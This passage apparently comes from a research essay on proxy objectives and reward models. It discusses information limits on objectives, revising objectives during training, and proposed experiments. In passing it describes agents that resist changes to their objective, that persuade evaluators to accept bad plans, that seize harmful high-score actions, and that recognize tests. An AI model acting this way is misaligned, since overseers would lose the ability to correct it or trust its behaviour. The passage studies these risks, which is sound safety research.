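The theorem about perfect optimizers applies to an objective that the designer fixes in advance. In the simple case with a million groups, if the designer could wait until the agent had found out which group was attainable, only that group would matter, and the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.33. Nearly all of the 2.3 million bits are needed because the designer has to plan for situations that never arise.

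Marklund and colleagues agree that fixing the objective in advance is "clearly not optimal". They suggest that the designer could give feedback as the agent acts, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from the environment what the designer wants. They have not worked out when these changes would prevent a catastrophe.

Revising a proxy requires somebody to judge a proposed outcome correctly before it becomes irreversible. This gets harder when no person would have thought of the plan, and persuasive agents can make bad plans look good. Even without deception, cattle breeders took almost 40 years to add fertility to their national evaluations. An agent that maximizes its current objective also has a reason to avoid changes to it, since they would usually lower its expected score on that objective.

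The evidence from language models is mixed. Wolf and colleagues found that fresh feedback improved their policies, but the gains leveled off after three rounds. Wang and colleagues argue that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up with the same blind spots. The gap would then appear to close because the evaluator no longer detected it.

Proxies might also improve as AI becomes more capable, since developers can use stronger models to judge outputs and write tests. The smaller gaps of stronger models on SpecBench are little evidence for this, because every model was given the same tests. Zhao and colleagues argue that greater capability does not remove the mismatch between passing the tests and meeting the specification. Better proxies would solve the problem only if their worst errors became rarer at least as fast as optimizers got better at finding them.

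### Experiments that could tell these views apart

The most direct test would repeat the successful forecast over a much longer range. Researchers could publish competing curves, such as the three in the table, and then train a policy with reinforcement learning to at least three times the distance at which true value peaked. The tasks should have exact answers, so that true value can still be measured reliably far from the starting policy. At three times the peak distance, the predictions are −3, −0.3 and 0.4 in units of the peak gain, so the experiment would not need to be very precise to distinguish them.

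Researchers should also train many policies of increasing capability against the same reward model, including some that can reason about how it works. Gao and colleagues list further work on both policy size and deliberate manipulation. If the turning point moved smoothly across ten or more policies, extrapolation would be easier to defend. A sudden jump would support the warning that weak optimizers are a poor guide to strong ones.

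A simulation whose designers know exactly which outcomes are safe could test the claim about information. They would train reward models on more and more comparisons, give each model to a planner that can find the optimal policy, and record how many comparisons it took to keep true value above the threshold. They would then repeat this with outcomes that were harder to attain. If making outcomes ten times harder to attain required about ten times as many comparisons, real reward models would behave much as the theorem describes. If the number hardly changed, generalization would account for most of the reward models' success, as Grace expects.

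Developers could test the value of revising objectives by using the same number of human labels in two ways. One group of policies would train against a reward model built from all the labels at the start, and the other against a reward model updated as labels were added during training. Repeating the comparison with stronger policies would show whether the advantage of revision grows or disappears.

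Testing Grace's point about maximizers requires finished systems. A researcher could give agents of different capability routine work, occasionally leave open an unusual, harmful action that would greatly increase their score, and measure how often they take it. A weak pseudo-agent would usually carry on with its routine, while a strong maximizer would take the harmful action whenever it noticed the opportunity. The researcher would also have to check that the agent had noticed the opportunity and had not recognized the test, because otherwise a strong maximizer could look harmless.
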